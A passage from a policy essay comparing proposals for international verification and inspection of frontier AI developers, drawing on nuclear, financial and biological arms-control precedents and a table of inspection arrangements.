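Ryan's other requirement is legitimacy, because he argues that countries are more likely to follow rules they helped to shape. Developing countries appear in Amodei's essay only as recipients of benefits, although many have weak cyber defences and hospitals that couldn't cope with a sudden epidemic. Excluding them would also weaken the democracies' claim to write the rules, which rests on letting others take part.

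He proposes four steps. The UN General Assembly would start a process on verifying frontier AI before the next big jump in capability. The states most exposed to biological and cyber attacks would play a central part in setting standards for testing and reporting. Arms control experts would design inspections that could work between governments that don't trust each other. A body with broader membership than any one coalition would have authority to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them if necessary.

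The point about verification is hard to answer because even perfect inspections in California would not prevent an accident in Hangzhou. But inviting China into a UN process wouldn't get inspectors into Hangzhou either, and the nuclear precedent supports Ryan's argument less than he suggests. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep their nuclear weapons, and IAEA inspectors have no general right to examine those weapons. They mostly check countries that have agreed not to build any. If AI followed this pattern, inspectors would visit Brazil and Indonesia while the American and Chinese frontier developers remained largely exempt.

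Ryan gives no evidence that countries follow rules better when they have helped to write them. The claim seems plausible, but there is at least one counterexample. The Group of Seven set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to write rules against money laundering. More than 200 countries and territories have since committed to its standards, although most are not full members and had no say in the original rules. They have a strong incentive to comply, because foreign banks may avoid a country that the task force lists as a weak performer. These governments may still not enforce the rules vigorously.

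The most common reply to proposals like Ryan's is that universal talks are slow and often fail. Ryan himself gives the best example, the Biological Weapons Convention. Governments spent years negotiating a system for checking compliance with it, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft, and the convention still has no inspectors. Ryan concludes that governments should start designing inspections early. That is fair, but frontier models change every few months, so governments would need some other protection in the meantime.

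A coalition could provide that protection while gradually admitting more countries, as Amodei intends. Ryan worries that wider participation would remain only a goal. Founding members could reduce that risk by publishing the conditions for joining and letting applicants comment on standards before they are fixed. If the coalition then kept out a country that met the conditions, anyone could at least see that safety wasn't the reason.

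### Who could inspect whom

There are more possibilities than a closed club and a world government. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, describe four kinds of institution that could share the work:

- A commission would assess the science, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does.
- A governance organisation would set safety standards and perhaps monitor compliance. Their precedents include the IAEA and the Financial Action Task Force.
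- A collaborative would give poorer countries access to advanced AI, much as Gavi does with vaccines.
- A joint research project would work on safety, along the lines of CERN, the European physics laboratory.

Several of these could exist alongside a coalition. A scientific commission, for example, could work without anyone opening a laboratory to a rival. Monitoring requires that access, and Ho and colleagues thought it would be very difficult across major geopolitical divides, though they noted that rival powers might share an interest in safety. The main options differ most on monitoring.

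| Arrangement | Who could inspect whom | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Open coalition | Members could inspect one another's developers | Chinese developers, unless China joins |
| US–China core agreement | Each of the two could inspect the other's developers | Other countries would have to trust what the two reported |
| Universal body | International inspectors could visit developers in any member state | States that stay out, and anything the great powers exempt |

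An agreement between the United States and China would be the most efficient way to address accidents at the frontier, because nearly all of the most capable developers are in those two countries. It wouldn't be enough for long, because the falling cost of training would eventually let developers in dozens of countries build dangerous models. The two governments would then need other countries' cooperation, and might regret not seeking it earlier.

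The United States and the Soviet Union similarly agreed on much of the text of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1967 and then opened it to other countries. France and China joined only in 1992. India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and all three have nuclear weapons. A core agreement can therefore realistically expand, but some countries may stay out and still develop the technology.

Britain had trouble getting to test Mythos 5.1, but the United States might still let Chinese inspectors into a frontier developer in exchange for similar access in China. Under a 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, the United States let Soviet inspectors monitor a missile plant in Utah around the clock because American inspectors could do the same at a plant in Russia. China has frontier developers that the United States would very much like to inspect, while Britain could offer a good testing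 institute but few frontier developers.

Countries with no frontier developers have even less to trade, so they are unlikely to win inspection rights under any of these arrangements. They could still ask for test results, prompt warnings and compensation when something goes wrong. The Paris Declaration, which Sierra Leone and Bahrain signed alongside much richer countries, covers some of this. Its signatories promised a public repository of findings and recognised that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including "where harm crosses borders", according to Government.nl. They did not say which court would hear such cases or who would pay.
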